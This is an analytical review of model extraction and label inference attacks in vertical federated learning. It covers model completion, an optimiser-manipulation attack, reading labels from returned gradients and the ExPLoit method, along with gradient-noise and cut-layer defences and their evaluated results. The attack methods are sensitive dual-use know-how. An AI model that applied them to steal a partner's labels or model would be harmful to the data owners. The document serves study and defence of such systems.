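# Model extraction from vertical federated learning by a participant that holds part of the features

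## What is vertical federated learning, and what counts as stealing its model?

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets several organisations jointly train a machine-learning model when each holds different information about the same people or items. Each organisation keeps its raw data and shares only intermediate results of the computation. VFL grew out of federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016 for training a model across millions of mobile phones without collecting their data. Researchers soon extended the idea to small groups of companies and institutions, as Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) recount in *Vertical Federated Learning*. In one case from their survey, the Chinese bank WeBank worked with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers.

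How widely companies use VFL is unclear. Liu, Kang and colleagues describe strong growth in commercial projects, while Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, report that very few systems have reached real use. Both surveys have authors at WeBank, so unequal access to the industry probably doesn't explain the difference.

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will default. It has their incomes and account balances, and it knows which past customers repaid. A retailer has purchase histories for many of the same people. The bank is called the *active party* because it holds the labels (the outcomes that the model learns to predict). The retailer is a *passive party* because it holds features (input columns) but no labels. A VFL system can have several passive parties, and the active party may or may not have features of its own. Liu, Kang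 and colleagues note that partners from different industries are inclined to cooperate rather than compete, though a retailer that offers store credit might well want its own credit model.

### One round of training

Before training, the two companies have to find the customers they share. They usually use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that gives both sides the common identifiers and hides the rest. Most VFL research assumes that every record then has an exact match. Wu and colleagues checked this assumption on WikiDBs, a collection of 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, by treating each database as a separate party. Only 0.2% of the potential pairs matched fully, 3.5% matched in part, 70.9% shared columns but no identical records, and 25.4% had no columns in common. The 0.2% is a poor estimate for banks and retailers, because these are small encyclopedic tables,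 averaging 118 rows, and companies can often match customers by phone number. It is still a reason to be careful with experiments that assume perfect matching.

VFL can train decision trees and linear models, but most of the recent research concerns neural networks. The joint network comes in pieces. Each party runs a *bottom model* on its own features, and the active party also runs a *top model* that combines the results into a prediction. One round then goes as follows:

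1. The bank picks a batch of shared customers and sends their identifiers to the retailer.
2. Each company runs its bottom model on its own columns. For a given customer the retailer computes $h_R = G_R(x_R; \theta_R)$, where $x_R$ is the purchase data and $\theta_R$ the bottom model's adjustable weights. The output $h_R$ is a vector called an *embedding*, and the retailer sends it to the bank.
3. The bank puts $h_R$ together with its own embedding $h_B$ and runs the top model, $\hat{y} = F(h_B, h_R; \psi)$. It compares the prediction $\hat{y}$ with the true label $y$ by means of a loss $L$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.
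4. The bank calculates how the loss would change with each weight it holds and adjusts those weights. It also calculates $g_R = \partial L / \partial h_R$, which expresses how the loss would change with the retailer's embedding, and sends this *returned gradient* to the retailer.
5. The retailer applies the chain rule, $\partial L / \partial \theta_R = g_R \cdot \partial h_R / \partial \theta_R$, and adjusts its bottom model.

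A pass through all the shared customers is an *epoch*. With 10,000 customers in batches of 100, an epoch takes 100 rounds, and the retailer receives 10,000 gradients if the bank sends one for each customer. Some protocols exchange messages less often and let each party make several local updates between exchanges. In experiments with *VFLAIR*, a software library and benchmark for VFL (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a model for handwritten digits needed 180 rounds to reach a set accuracy with the ordinary protocol and 143 with five local updates per exchange. On another image dataset, the number of rounds fell from 60 to 29.

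Suppose each embedding is a single number, 1.0 from the bank and 0.5 from the retailer. The top model multiplies the bank's embedding by 1 and the retailer's by 2, then adds the results to get 2, which the logistic function turns into a default probability of 0.88. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient returned to the retailer is 2 × (0.88 − 0) = 1.76 if the customer repaid (label 0), and 2 × (0.88 − 1) = −0.24 if the customer defaulted (label 1). This gradient depends on a weight in the top model, the bank's embedding and the label, none of which the retailer knows. A real embedding has many dimensions and a real top model may have several layers, but the returned gradient still combines the same kinds of information. Many VFL designs encrypt these messages or add noise to them, which gives a participant less information than in this example.

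A bottom model, the piece the retailer already has, seems mostly to extract features, while the top model does most of the mapping from those features to a label. In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, that is, how much knowing one reveals about the other. They used five image datasets, divided the image columns among up to 16 passive parties, and gave the active party only the labels. The highest mutual information in the top model was between 13 and 307 times the highest in the bottom models, and the gap widened as the number of parties grew.

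The accompanying proof that mutual information with the label rises with depth is less convincing than the measurements. It assumes that once a layer's output is known, the layer's input gives no further information about the label. But a layer that computes a fixed function of its input also cannot create information about the true label, so under both conditions the mutual information would stay constant through the network. The measured rise probably reflects how easily the estimation method could recover the label from each layer.

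Some VFL systems have no trainable top model, and the active party instead adds up the embeddings and applies a fixed function. Zou and colleagues found that this led to little or no loss of accuracy on most of their datasets. A passive party in such a system has no top-model weights to copy, but it still lacks the other parties' features and bottom models.

### Prediction after training

When a new applicant comes to the bank, the two companies repeat the forward half of a round. The bank sends the applicant's identifier, the retailer returns an embedding, and the top model produces the prediction. Neither company can make the prediction alone, so expelling a suspect party typically means rebuilding the whole system, according to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

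The retailer does not necessarily learn the result. According to Zhao, Lu and colleagues, the active party has no duty to disclose the prediction or even the task, and a passive party may not know how many classes the model distinguishes. By contrast, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, list the model's confidence scores among the things an attacker inside the system may see. In practice, what the retailer sees presumably depends on the contract. A retailer that offers credit at the checkout would at least see who gets approved.

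A participant can therefore query the joint model in two ways. In a *gradient query*, it submits an embedding during training and receives a gradient. In a *prediction query*, it obtains the model's output for an input. Every passive party makes gradient queries during ordinary VFL training.

### Why horizontal federated learning leaves nothing to extract

Two banks with the same columns on different customers would use horizontal federated learning instead. Peng, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Federated Learning*, set out the usual procedure. A server sends the current model to every client, each client trains it on its own records, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more records:

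$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} N_m\, \theta_m^{(t+1)}$$

Here $\theta_m^{(t+1)}$ are the weights from client $m$, $N_m$ is its number of records and $N$ is the total. The server then sends the average back to the clients. *Federated Machine Learning* (2019), an early account of both architectures, notes that all participants in the horizontal one share the final model parameters. A survey by Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, describes the same loop.

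Every client thus ends up with the complete model and can use it on its own, without having to reconstruct it. The owner worries that a client will keep its copy for private use or pass it on. Two recent proposals, *EmbTracker* (2026) and *BlackCATT* (2026), give each client a differently watermarked copy, so that a leaked model can be traced to the client that leaked it. Peng and colleagues conclude that model stealing matters more in the vertical case, where no party has the full model.

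Split federated learning falls between horizontal and vertical federated learning. As in horizontal learning, clients hold whole inputs and labels, but they hold only the first layers of the network. A server holds the layers beyond the *cut layer*. Many published measurements of model extraction come from this setting and do not carry over directly to a retailer that has half the columns and no labels.

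### What counts as a copy

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a model extraction attack as an attempt to reproduce what a model does. The typical target is a commercial prediction service. The attacker sends it inputs, records the outputs and trains a *surrogate model* on the pairs. The surrogate may have a quite different architecture from the original. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes copying the model file off a server separately, as direct theft.

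Yu and colleagues point out two ways in which VFL changes the attacker's position. The retailer cannot choose a complete input, because it does not control the bank's columns, but it does receive gradients, which an ordinary customer of a prediction service never sees. Yu and colleagues define extraction in VFL as one party's attempt to obtain another party's part of the model, and either party can be the attacker. But a surrogate that predicts the joint model's decisions from purchase data alone could serve the retailer just as well as the top model, even if nothing inside the surrogate resembles the bank's half.

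Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish three goals in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Below, $f$ is the original model and $s$ is the surrogate.

- *Functional equivalence* requires $s(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$, including inputs that would never occur in practice.
- *Fidelity* is the probability that $s$ and $f$ give the same label on inputs from some chosen population, mistakes included.
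- *Accuracy* is the probability that $s$ gives the correct label, whatever $f$ does.

Recovering identical weights would be an even stricter goal, but nobody can do it from inputs and outputs alone. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Functional equivalence is also infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct small two-layer networks for which an attacker needs on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take and $k$ grows with the width of the network. The retailer also lacks some of the inputs that $f$ takes.

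Accuracy and fidelity are the practical measures, then. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, compute both as simple fractions over a test set. For the retailer, fidelity over $N$ customers would be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[s(x_{R,i}) = f(x_{B,i}, x_{R,i})\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. The surrogate sees only the retailer's columns, and the joint model sees both sets.

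A surrogate can have high fidelity and low accuracy, or the reverse. If the joint model judges 60 of 100 customers correctly, a surrogate that repeats all its answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. If the retailer instead finds a better source of labels and trains a surrogate that is right about 95 customers, its accuracy is 95%, but its fidelity is only between 55% and 65%, given that there are only two possible answers, default or no default.

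With two classes, a joint model of accuracy $a$ and a surrogate of accuracy $b$ must agree on a fraction of cases between $|a + b - 1|$ and $1 - |a - b|$. If a study reports 90% accuracy for the original and 85% for the surrogate, fidelity could be from 75% to 95%. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report both accuracy and fidelity, and add that the surrogate's accuracy means little without the original's. The 47 papers they reviewed on stealing image classifiers often omit fidelity.

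Even together, accuracy and fidelity can overstate how good a copy is when one answer is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers default, and the joint model flags 50 customers, 30 of them correctly. A surrogate that predicts repayment for everyone has 95% accuracy and 95% fidelity, even though it has copied nothing. For a task like credit scoring, an extraction result needs to be compared with such a trivial predictor and with a model the participant could have trained without an attack.

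Which measure matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues separate theft, where the attacker wants to use a good model and accuracy is enough, from reconnaissance, where the attacker needs fidelity because it wants a stand-in on which to prepare further attacks.

### How far the participant is willing to go

An *honest-but-curious* (or semi-honest) participant follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Such a retailer sends truthful embeddings, stores every returned gradient, and later trains its surrogate on its own machines. The bank can't notice this because the exchange looks the same as usual.

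A *malicious* participant departs from the protocol. The retailer might send embeddings that correspond to no real customer, to see what gradients come back, or change how its bottom model learns. A malicious bank could return altered gradients that make the retailer's bottom model reveal more. This attacker can learn more, but Yu and colleagues note that it typically has to keep the joint model accurate to avoid making the other side suspicious. Several participants may also collude and pool their information.

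Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. Many attacks on VFL assume the attacker has a small set of *auxiliary data*, such as labelled records from outside the training protocol. Zhao, Lu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a passive party that does not know the task. They reviewed backdoor attacks, in which a participant trains a hidden trigger into the model, and judged that none would remain feasible without knowledge of the task. The same objection applies to extraction attacks that rely on labelled examples, but it seems too strict for some partnerships. A retailer whose partner is a bank can make a fair guess at the model's purpose, and if it runs a store card, it already knows some defaulters.

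### Two meanings of partial stealing

The literature uses "partial" stealing for two different problems. In VFL, the attacker holds only some of the features and tries to copy a model that uses all of them. In the other problem, the attacker can submit complete inputs but wants to copy the model's behaviour on only some classes, such as an animal classifier's ability to tell dogs from wolves. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Okada and co-workers on this second problem, in which a surrogate for a subset of the classes scored higher than a surrogate for all of them with the same number of queries. This result is not evidence that a retailer could copy the bank's model from purchase data, because copying fewer classes made the task easier, while missing features can only make it harder.

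## How much of the joint model can part of the features reveal?

A retailer that sets out to copy the joint model could be after three different things. Write the joint model as $f(x_B, x_R) = F(G_B(x_B), G_R(x_R))$, where $G_B$ and $G_R$ are the bottom models of the bank and the retailer and $F$ is the top model. The retailer already has $x_R$ and $G_R$. It might want:

- a *standalone predictor*, $s(x_R)$, which scores customers from purchase data alone;
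- a *top-model copy*, which imitates $F$ and still needs the bank's embedding for every customer;
- a *full copy*, which imitates $F$ and $G_B$ together and runs on both companies' raw columns.

Only the standalone predictor would still work after the partnership ends. But its accuracy is limited, because customers with identical purchase data can have very different bank accounts.

### The best predictor from one party's columns

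Call the attacker's features $x_a$ and everyone else's $x_b$. The attacker chooses a surrogate $s(x_a)$ to get as close as possible to the joint score $f(x_a, x_b)$, measured by squared error. Let $m(x_a) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_a]$ be the average joint score of all customers who share the same $x_a$. Then the expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - s)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - m)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m - s)^2\big]$$

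The product term that would normally appear is zero, because among customers with the same $x_a$ the difference $m - s$ is constant and the deviations $f - m$ cancel out. The attacker has no influence on the first part, and can bring the second part to zero by choosing $s = m$. So the best surrogate is the conditional average, and the error that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_a)\big].$$

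This error arises when two customers have the same purchase history but only one is overdrawn. The joint model can give them different scores, but the surrogate can't. More training rounds, more queries or a bigger network don't reduce this error.

If the attacker wants to match decisions rather than scores, its best choice is the most common decision among customers with the same $x_a$. The highest possible fidelity is then $\mathbb{E}[\max_c P(d = c \mid x_a)]$, where $d$ is the joint model's decision and $c$ runs over the possible decisions. The most common decision can differ from the one the average score would give. If 80% of these customers score −1 and 20% score +10, the average is 1.2, but most decisions are negative.

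Suppose the joint score is $a + b$ and the bank approves a customer when the score is positive. The attacker's feature $a$ is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the bank's feature $b$ is −2 or 2 with equal probability. The last two columns below give the largest share of decisions the attacker can match for each value of $a$. The first of these columns assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, and the second assumes that $b$ has the same sign as $a$ 90% of the time.

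| $a$ | Score if $b = -2$ | Score if $b = 2$ | Best match, independent | Best match, same sign 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | −1 | 100% | 100% |
| −1 | −3 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | | 75% | 95% |

The correlation also cuts the unavoidable squared error from 4 to 1.44, or from 44% of the score's variance to 9%. With independent features, the best surrogate score is $a$, and the error is the variance of $b$. With correlated features, $b$ averages 1.6 when $a$ is positive and −1.6 when $a$ is negative, so the attacker adds that average to $a$.

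The attacker has one of the two features in both cases, so its share of the features does not determine the limit. The limit depends on how much the other party's features affect the score and how well the attacker's features predict them. Peng and colleagues raise a similar concern that when parties hold different kinds of data, such as images and text, correlations between the two kinds can expose sensitive attributes even if each party sees only part of the data.

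The discussion so far covers customers about whom the attacker knows only $x_a$. For customers in the training set, the attacker has also received gradients. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues gave a passive party the left half of every image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. After VFL training, the party added an output layer to its bottom model and trained the combined model on 40 labelled images, a method known as model completion. The completed model correctly classified 80.2% of the training images and 63.0% of new ones, probably because the returned gradients had already fitted the bottom model to the training labels. The lower figure is the relevant one for a retailer that wants to score new applicants.

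### What a copy of the top model adds

Even if the attacker knows the exact rule $a + b$, it can't tell whether a customer with $a = 1$ has a score of 3 or −1, so it matches only 75% of decisions when the features are independent.

An active party is in a similar position when a partner leaves, since it keeps the real top model but loses the partner's embeddings. In *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a two-party VFL model on CIFAR-10, with each party holding half of each image. The joint model was 74.5% accurate. When the passive party left and the active party replaced the missing embedding with zeros, accuracy fell to 51.2%. A model trained from the start on only the active party's half did better, at 62.8%.

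Zeros are a poor guess for the missing embedding, and the top model had learned to rely on both embeddings. Sun and colleagues therefore left out the passive party's embedding at random during training to teach the top model to work without it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this raised accuracy after the passive party left from 26.65% to as much as 33.85%. A model trained only on the active party's half reached 34.02%, so even with the real top model, the active party did no better than it could have done alone.

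A copy of the top model would become more useful if the retailer later obtained banking data, perhaps from a credit bureau. But the retailer would need a full copy of the joint model, including the bank's bottom model, to turn that data into embeddings that fit the copied top model.

The obstacle to a full copy is that the retailer never sees the bank's columns. In the example above, the bank could store $b$ with the opposite sign and subtract it instead of adding it. Every score and gradient would stay the same, so the retailer cannot tell which rule the bank uses, however many queries it makes. Functional equivalence therefore looks impossible for a participant with no examples of the other party's data.

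### What the party could have done alone

The rule "approve if $a$ is positive" gives the attacker 95% fidelity in the example with correlated features and 75% when the features are independent. A retailer could arrive at such a rule by common sense, or from its own records of who paid their store-card bills, without receiving any messages from the bank. So 95% fidelity does not prove that the retailer has copied anything.

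The fair comparison is with a model that the party trains alone, using the same features and the same labels as in the attack. Only the gain over that model came from the joint model:

$$\text{gain} = Q(\text{features, labels, messages}) - Q(\text{features, labels})$$

Here $Q$ is the accuracy or fidelity, on new customers, of the best model the party manages to build from what is in the brackets.

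Fu and colleagues made this comparison on their half-images. With 40 labels, the attack was 63.0% accurate on new images, while a model with the same architecture, trained alone from random weights, was 16.8% accurate, a gap of 46 percentage points. With 320 labels, the gap shrank to 32 points (63.9% against 32.2%) because the extra labels barely improved the attack but nearly doubled the accuracy of the model trained alone.

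These gains are probably too high. Both models used MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, but Fu and colleagues left out the usual flipping and cropping so that the method would work on other kinds of data too. A party training alone on images would have no reason to leave out these steps, and it could also start from a publicly available image model instead of random weights.

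Some studies compare the attack with a model trained on the attacker's features and *all* the labels. This comparison estimates how close the attack came to the limit of those features, but it doesn't measure how much the attacker gained, since the attacker doesn't have all the labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Sun and colleagues, the passive party's model was 58.0% accurate with 400 labels, while a model trained from scratch on the same half-images with all the labels was 59.7% accurate. The attack came within two points of what this training procedure could get from half an image, but was 16.5 points short of the joint model. Sun and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a model trained on only the half-images and the 400 labels, so the gain is unknown.

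The 59.7% isn't a true limit either, because the attacker in Fu and colleagues' experiment scored 63.9% with half-images from the same dataset and fewer labels. A trained model can fall well short of the best possible predictor, so an attack that matches the model's accuracy may still have room to improve.

### Varying the attacker's share

Three studies have varied the share of features one party holds, all in VFL. The question doesn't arise in split federated learning, because clients hold whole inputs. The studies scored the attacker against the true labels, so their figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the joint model. None of them reported how well the attacker could have done alone with the same labels, so they don't show how its gain from the joint model depends on its share of the features.

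Fu and colleagues used Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, and gave the attacker 100 labels. With 12.5% of the features, an attacker that followed the protocol could hardly infer anything. An attacker that amplified the updates to its own bottom model, which made the joint model depend on it more, was about 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With more than 35% of the features, both attacks were more than 65% accurate. The joint model was 71.3% accurate when each side had half the features. At every share, both attacks were less accurate than a model trained on the attacker's features with all the labels. The same was true on TinyImageNet, a dataset of images in 200 classes.

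The gradual improvement on Criteo may be partly due to how Fu and colleagues divided the data. They converted the 39 original columns into 8,192 hashed dimensions and split these at random, so an attacker with an eighth of the dimensions had partial information from many columns. A real retailer would have complete columns, but only some of them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the original columns would be more realistic, but they wanted both sides to have useful data.

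When the attacker has whole columns, which ones it has seems to matter much more than how many. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, tested an attacker with no labels. It clusters the records by its own features, tries every way of assigning labels to the clusters, and keeps the assignment whose first-round gradient is most similar to the real one. With 10% of the features, the attacker was 91.2% accurate on a breast cancer dataset (three of 30 columns) but 50.8% accurate on a credit dataset (one of ten). In other runs on the cancer data, going from 28 columns in a two-party system to six in a four-party system lowered the attacker's accuracy only from 92.9% to 91.5%.

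Little of that 91.2% seems to have come from the joint model. Clustering by the three columns put 88.4% of the cases in the right group. The attacker needed the gradient only to learn which of the two groups was malignant, and a handful of labelled patients would probably have shown that too.

The credit results are even harder to interpret. With more than two columns, the attacker's accuracy settled at around 85.7%. But Jiang and colleagues report a ratio of close to 10 to 1 between the two labels, so a predictor that gave every customer the more common label would be right about 91% of the time.

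Adding parties also tends to reduce each party's share of the features. When Fu and colleagues divided images of breast tissue evenly among the participants, the attacker's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants and fell to 0.64 with ten. It rose to 0.76 when the attacker added two features that other participants also held. Such overlaps are common. For example, a bank and a finance company may both know a customer's income.

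In the mutual-information experiments by Liu and colleagues, each passive party's embeddings also carried less information about the labels as the number of parties grew. They attribute this to the top model doing more of the prediction, but each party also had fewer columns. Training a separate model on each party's columns would have shown how much of the decline came from the missing columns.

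Liu and colleagues also argue that label inference succeeds mainly when the labels match natural groups in the features. To test this, they kept the features and changed the task. On handwritten digits, model completion scored 93.9% when the labels were the ten digits, but only 18.7% when they were "odd" and "even". Most of this drop comes from the scoring. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, Liu and colleagues divided the accuracy by the chance level of the new task (50%) and multiplied it by that of the old one (10%), so even a perfect attack on odd and even digits would score only 20%. Undoing the conversion gives an accuracy of 93.3%. The attack achieved 93% of the possible improvement over chance on the original task and 87% on the new one.

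When Liu and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five, the conversion made the reported score fall from 29.6% to 23.5%, even though the underlying accuracy rose to about 47%. That accuracy is 34% of the possible improvement over chance, up from 22% with ten classes. It is still plausible that a party whose columns have little to do with the labels will get a poor predictor, as the single credit column suggests, but these experiments are weak evidence for it.

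## How can a passive party with a few labels build a working predictor?

When training ends, the retailer still has its bottom model, which every gradient from the bank has helped to shape. Fu and colleagues showed that a passive party can turn this leftover piece into a predictor that runs without the bank. Their method, *model completion*, has three steps:

1. The party follows the protocol during training and keeps its bottom model.
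2. It attaches an output head, a few new layers with random weights that turn an embedding into class probabilities.
3. It trains the head and the bottom model together on a few labelled records and a much larger number of unlabelled ones.

The unlabelled records stop the model from simply memorising the few labels. For each one, the current model predicts class probabilities $p_i$, and the party uses a sharpened version of them as a provisional label:

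$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Fu and colleagues set $T$ to 0.8, which turns a 60–40 prediction into about 62–38, so over many steps the model's predictions become more confident. Training also blends pairs of records and their labels, which discourages abrupt changes in prediction between similar records. It weights the error on unlabelled records 50 times as heavily as the error on labelled ones.

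### Why the trained bottom model helps

In the earlier example with one-number embeddings, the bank returned a gradient of 1.76 for a customer who repaid and −0.24 for one who defaulted. Training moves an embedding in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the first customer's embedding goes down and the second's goes up. The retailer can only change the weights of its bottom model, not individual embeddings, so customers with similar purchases move together. After many rounds, shoppers who resemble defaulters tend to have higher embeddings than those who resemble good payers. The retailer can then use a few labelled customers to learn which end of the scale means default and roughly where to set the cutoff.

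The attacker in the main CIFAR-10 experiment had labels for 40 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.08%. *LADSG* (2025), a proposal for protecting labels, also cites this figure as typical. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy labels from its employees. This seems plausible for a question like "have you ever defaulted on a loan?", but the attacker in their experiments had the same number of labels for every class. If 5% of customers default, the retailer would need to ask about 1,000 people to find 50 defaulters.

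### Results on six datasets

All of these experiments use two-party VFL. The last three columns give accuracy on new records, except for breast tissue, where they give the F1 score. For CIFAR-100, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the top five guesses. In the active attack, the party also changes how its bottom model trains.

| Dataset | Passive party's share | Known labels | Joint model | Model completion | Active attack |
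|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | half of each image | 40 | 82.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | half of each image | 400 | 75.1% | 43.2% | 47.0% |
| CINIC-10 (a larger set with CIFAR-10's classes) | half of each image | 40 | 73.7% | 54.4% | 60.0% |
| Yahoo Answers (question topics) | half of each text | 100 | 71.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Criteo (ad clicks) | half of the hashed features | 100 | 71.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% |
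| Breast tissue | half of each patient's image patches | 70 | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

Model completion came within four points of the joint model on ad clicks but fell 32 points short on CIFAR-100. On the three general image datasets, it scored 17 to 19 points higher on training records than on new ones, while on the other three datasets it scored almost the same on both.

Fu and colleagues compared the attack with a model the passive party trained alone only on CIFAR-10. With ten labels, one per class, the attack was 52.4% accurate on new images, against 11.4% for the model trained alone. The gain on the other five datasets is unknown and could be much smaller. For example, a passive party classifying questions by topic could start from a public language model, which would probably do well with 100 labeled examples. In the breast tissue experiment, the passive party had complete image patches,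 each with the same label as the patches its partner held, so it may not have needed its partner much.

### Making the joint model depend on one party

In the active attack, the party changes its local optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes. The new rule takes larger steps while a weight's successive updates have the same sign, and smaller steps when the sign starts to alternate. The party's bottom model then becomes useful sooner than its partner's, so the top model comes to rely more on the party's embedding. The party ends up with a better bottom model to complete.

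The passive party's accuracy on new records rose by 5.6 points on CINIC-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100, but by less than half a point on CIFAR-10, Yahoo Answers and Criteo. The bank would have trouble noticing the attack from the joint model's accuracy, which fell by at most 1.4 points and rose slightly on two datasets.

The bank could use the same optimiser for its own bottom model. On CIFAR-100 this brought the attack down to 42.9%, about what an honest party gets from model completion. On CINIC-10 it made no real difference.

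### Defences that alter the gradients

The gradient is the only thing the bank sends back during training, so Fu and colleagues tried four ways of altering it, and tested them against the active attack on CIFAR-10, Criteo and breast tissue:

- adding random noise;
- sending only the largest values;
- a combination of noise and selection called privacy-preserving deep learning;
- rounding each value to one of a few levels, which they call discreteSGD.

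None of the defenses stopped the attack without an unacceptable loss in the joint model's performance. Lowering the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25% also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81.4% to around 40% with the combined method and around 60% with rounding. Sending only the largest tenth of the values lowered the F1 scores of both the attack and the joint model by about 0.30 on breast tissue and had no visible effect on either score for Criteo. Adding a small amount of noise made the attack stronger on CIFAR-10.

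Fu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's reliance on a well-trained bottom model, which the bank also needs. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because rounding reduced the bank's accuracy much less than the combined method did for the same protection. The bank's accuracy therefore doesn't have to fall in fixed proportion to the attack's.

### How much label information does a bottom model hold?

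Liu and colleagues, who see the bottom model mainly as a feature extractor, dispute the explanation for why model completion works. They argue that it works only because the classes in popular datasets already form natural groups. Pictures of ships, for example, look alike even without labels.

In the experiments with merged classes described earlier, Liu and colleagues also tried clustering, which sorts the embeddings into groups without labels. The joint model did about as well on the new tasks, while the reported scores of both attacks fell on all five datasets, largely because of the rescaling. Even after rescaling, model completion beat chance on all 15 new tasks in the two-party experiments. In those experiments, only clustering on photographed house numbers fell below random guessing (9.6% at its lowest, against 10% for guessing), although Liu and colleagues write that the attacks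 did so on both house numbers and German traffic signs.

They also measured the mutual information between the features and the labels, and found that it fell from task to task much as the attack scores did. But merging classes always loses information. A label that is equally likely to be any of ten digits carries 3.3 bits, while "odd or even" carries at most one bit. So the two trends would probably look alike even if the attack didn't depend on natural groups.

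The most useful part of the paper is the defence, in which Liu and colleagues moved the cut layer closer to the input, giving the passive party fewer layers and the active party more. The table shows the attack accuracy before and after they moved it by three layers in two-party VFL. The single passive party had all the features in these runs, so it was in a stronger position than the retailer.

| Dataset | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Completion, before | Completion, after |
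|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| House numbers | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The defence works well against clustering on three datasets, but a party with a few labels still gets a fairly good predictor of house numbers or traffic signs. (On traffic signs, model completion started out more accurate than the joint model itself, at 72.3%, probably because the attack scores include training records.)

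Fu and colleagues had seen a similar effect. When the attacker had only one of the network's 23 layers, the active attack on CIFAR-10 fell to around 18%, but on Criteo a single layer still gave about 63%.

Liu and colleagues describe the defence as free of overhead because the total number of layers stays the same, but it shifts computation to the active party. They acknowledge that embeddings from a shallower bottom model retain more of the raw data, so the active party could more easily reconstruct the passive party's features, a risk that a retailer might not accept.

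The same table is evidence against the strong form of their argument. Clustering the embeddings of the same images identified 20.5% of house numbers when the bottom model was shallow and 73.0% when it was deeper. The additional layers must have grouped the images more closely by digit, and gradients from the active party trained those layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that bottom models may capture some label information.

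The accuracies that Fu and colleagues measured are therefore still valid, and so is the gain on CIFAR-10 over training alone. It is still unclear whether the attacker needed the bank's gradients in particular or just a good feature extractor. A comparison with a bottom model that the party pre-trains on its own unlabelled records would help to answer this, but Fu and colleagues didn't include one.

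### Reading the labels from the gradients

Without a trainable top model, the active party converts the sum of the parties' class scores directly into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for class $i$ is then

$$g_i = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $y$ is the true class. Only the entry for the true class is negative, so a passive party that receives a gradient for each record can read off the label. Fu and colleagues recovered every training label on all six datasets this way.

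This attack is easier to disrupt than model completion. On CIFAR-10, combining noise and selection cut the attack's accuracy to 38.9%, while the joint model's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Rounding hardly helped because it rarely changes a gradient's sign. Fu and colleagues point out that a party could still use the labels it recovers for model completion.

A trainable top model hides the labels better, because its unknown weights affect every gradient. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, treat both the top model and the labels as unknowns to solve for. The attacker stores each embedding $z_i$ with its returned gradient $g_i$, and sets up a surrogate top model and an adjustable surrogate label $y'_i$ for each record. It then replays the training exchange and adjusts both until the gradients match, by minimising

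$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i - g'_i \rVert + \lambda_1\, \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[H(y'_i, p'_i)]}{H(P)} + \lambda_2\, D(P \,\Vert\, P')$$

Here $g'_i$ and $p'_i$ are the surrogate's gradient and prediction. The second term is a cross-entropy $H$, scaled by the entropy of the true label distribution $P$. It favours definite labels that agree with the surrogate's predictions. The third term penalises a difference between $P$ and the distribution of the surrogate labels, $P'$, so the attacker must know roughly how common each class is. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. Since the attacker can't check its labels, it repeats the procedure with up to 500 settings and keeps the result with the best gradient match.

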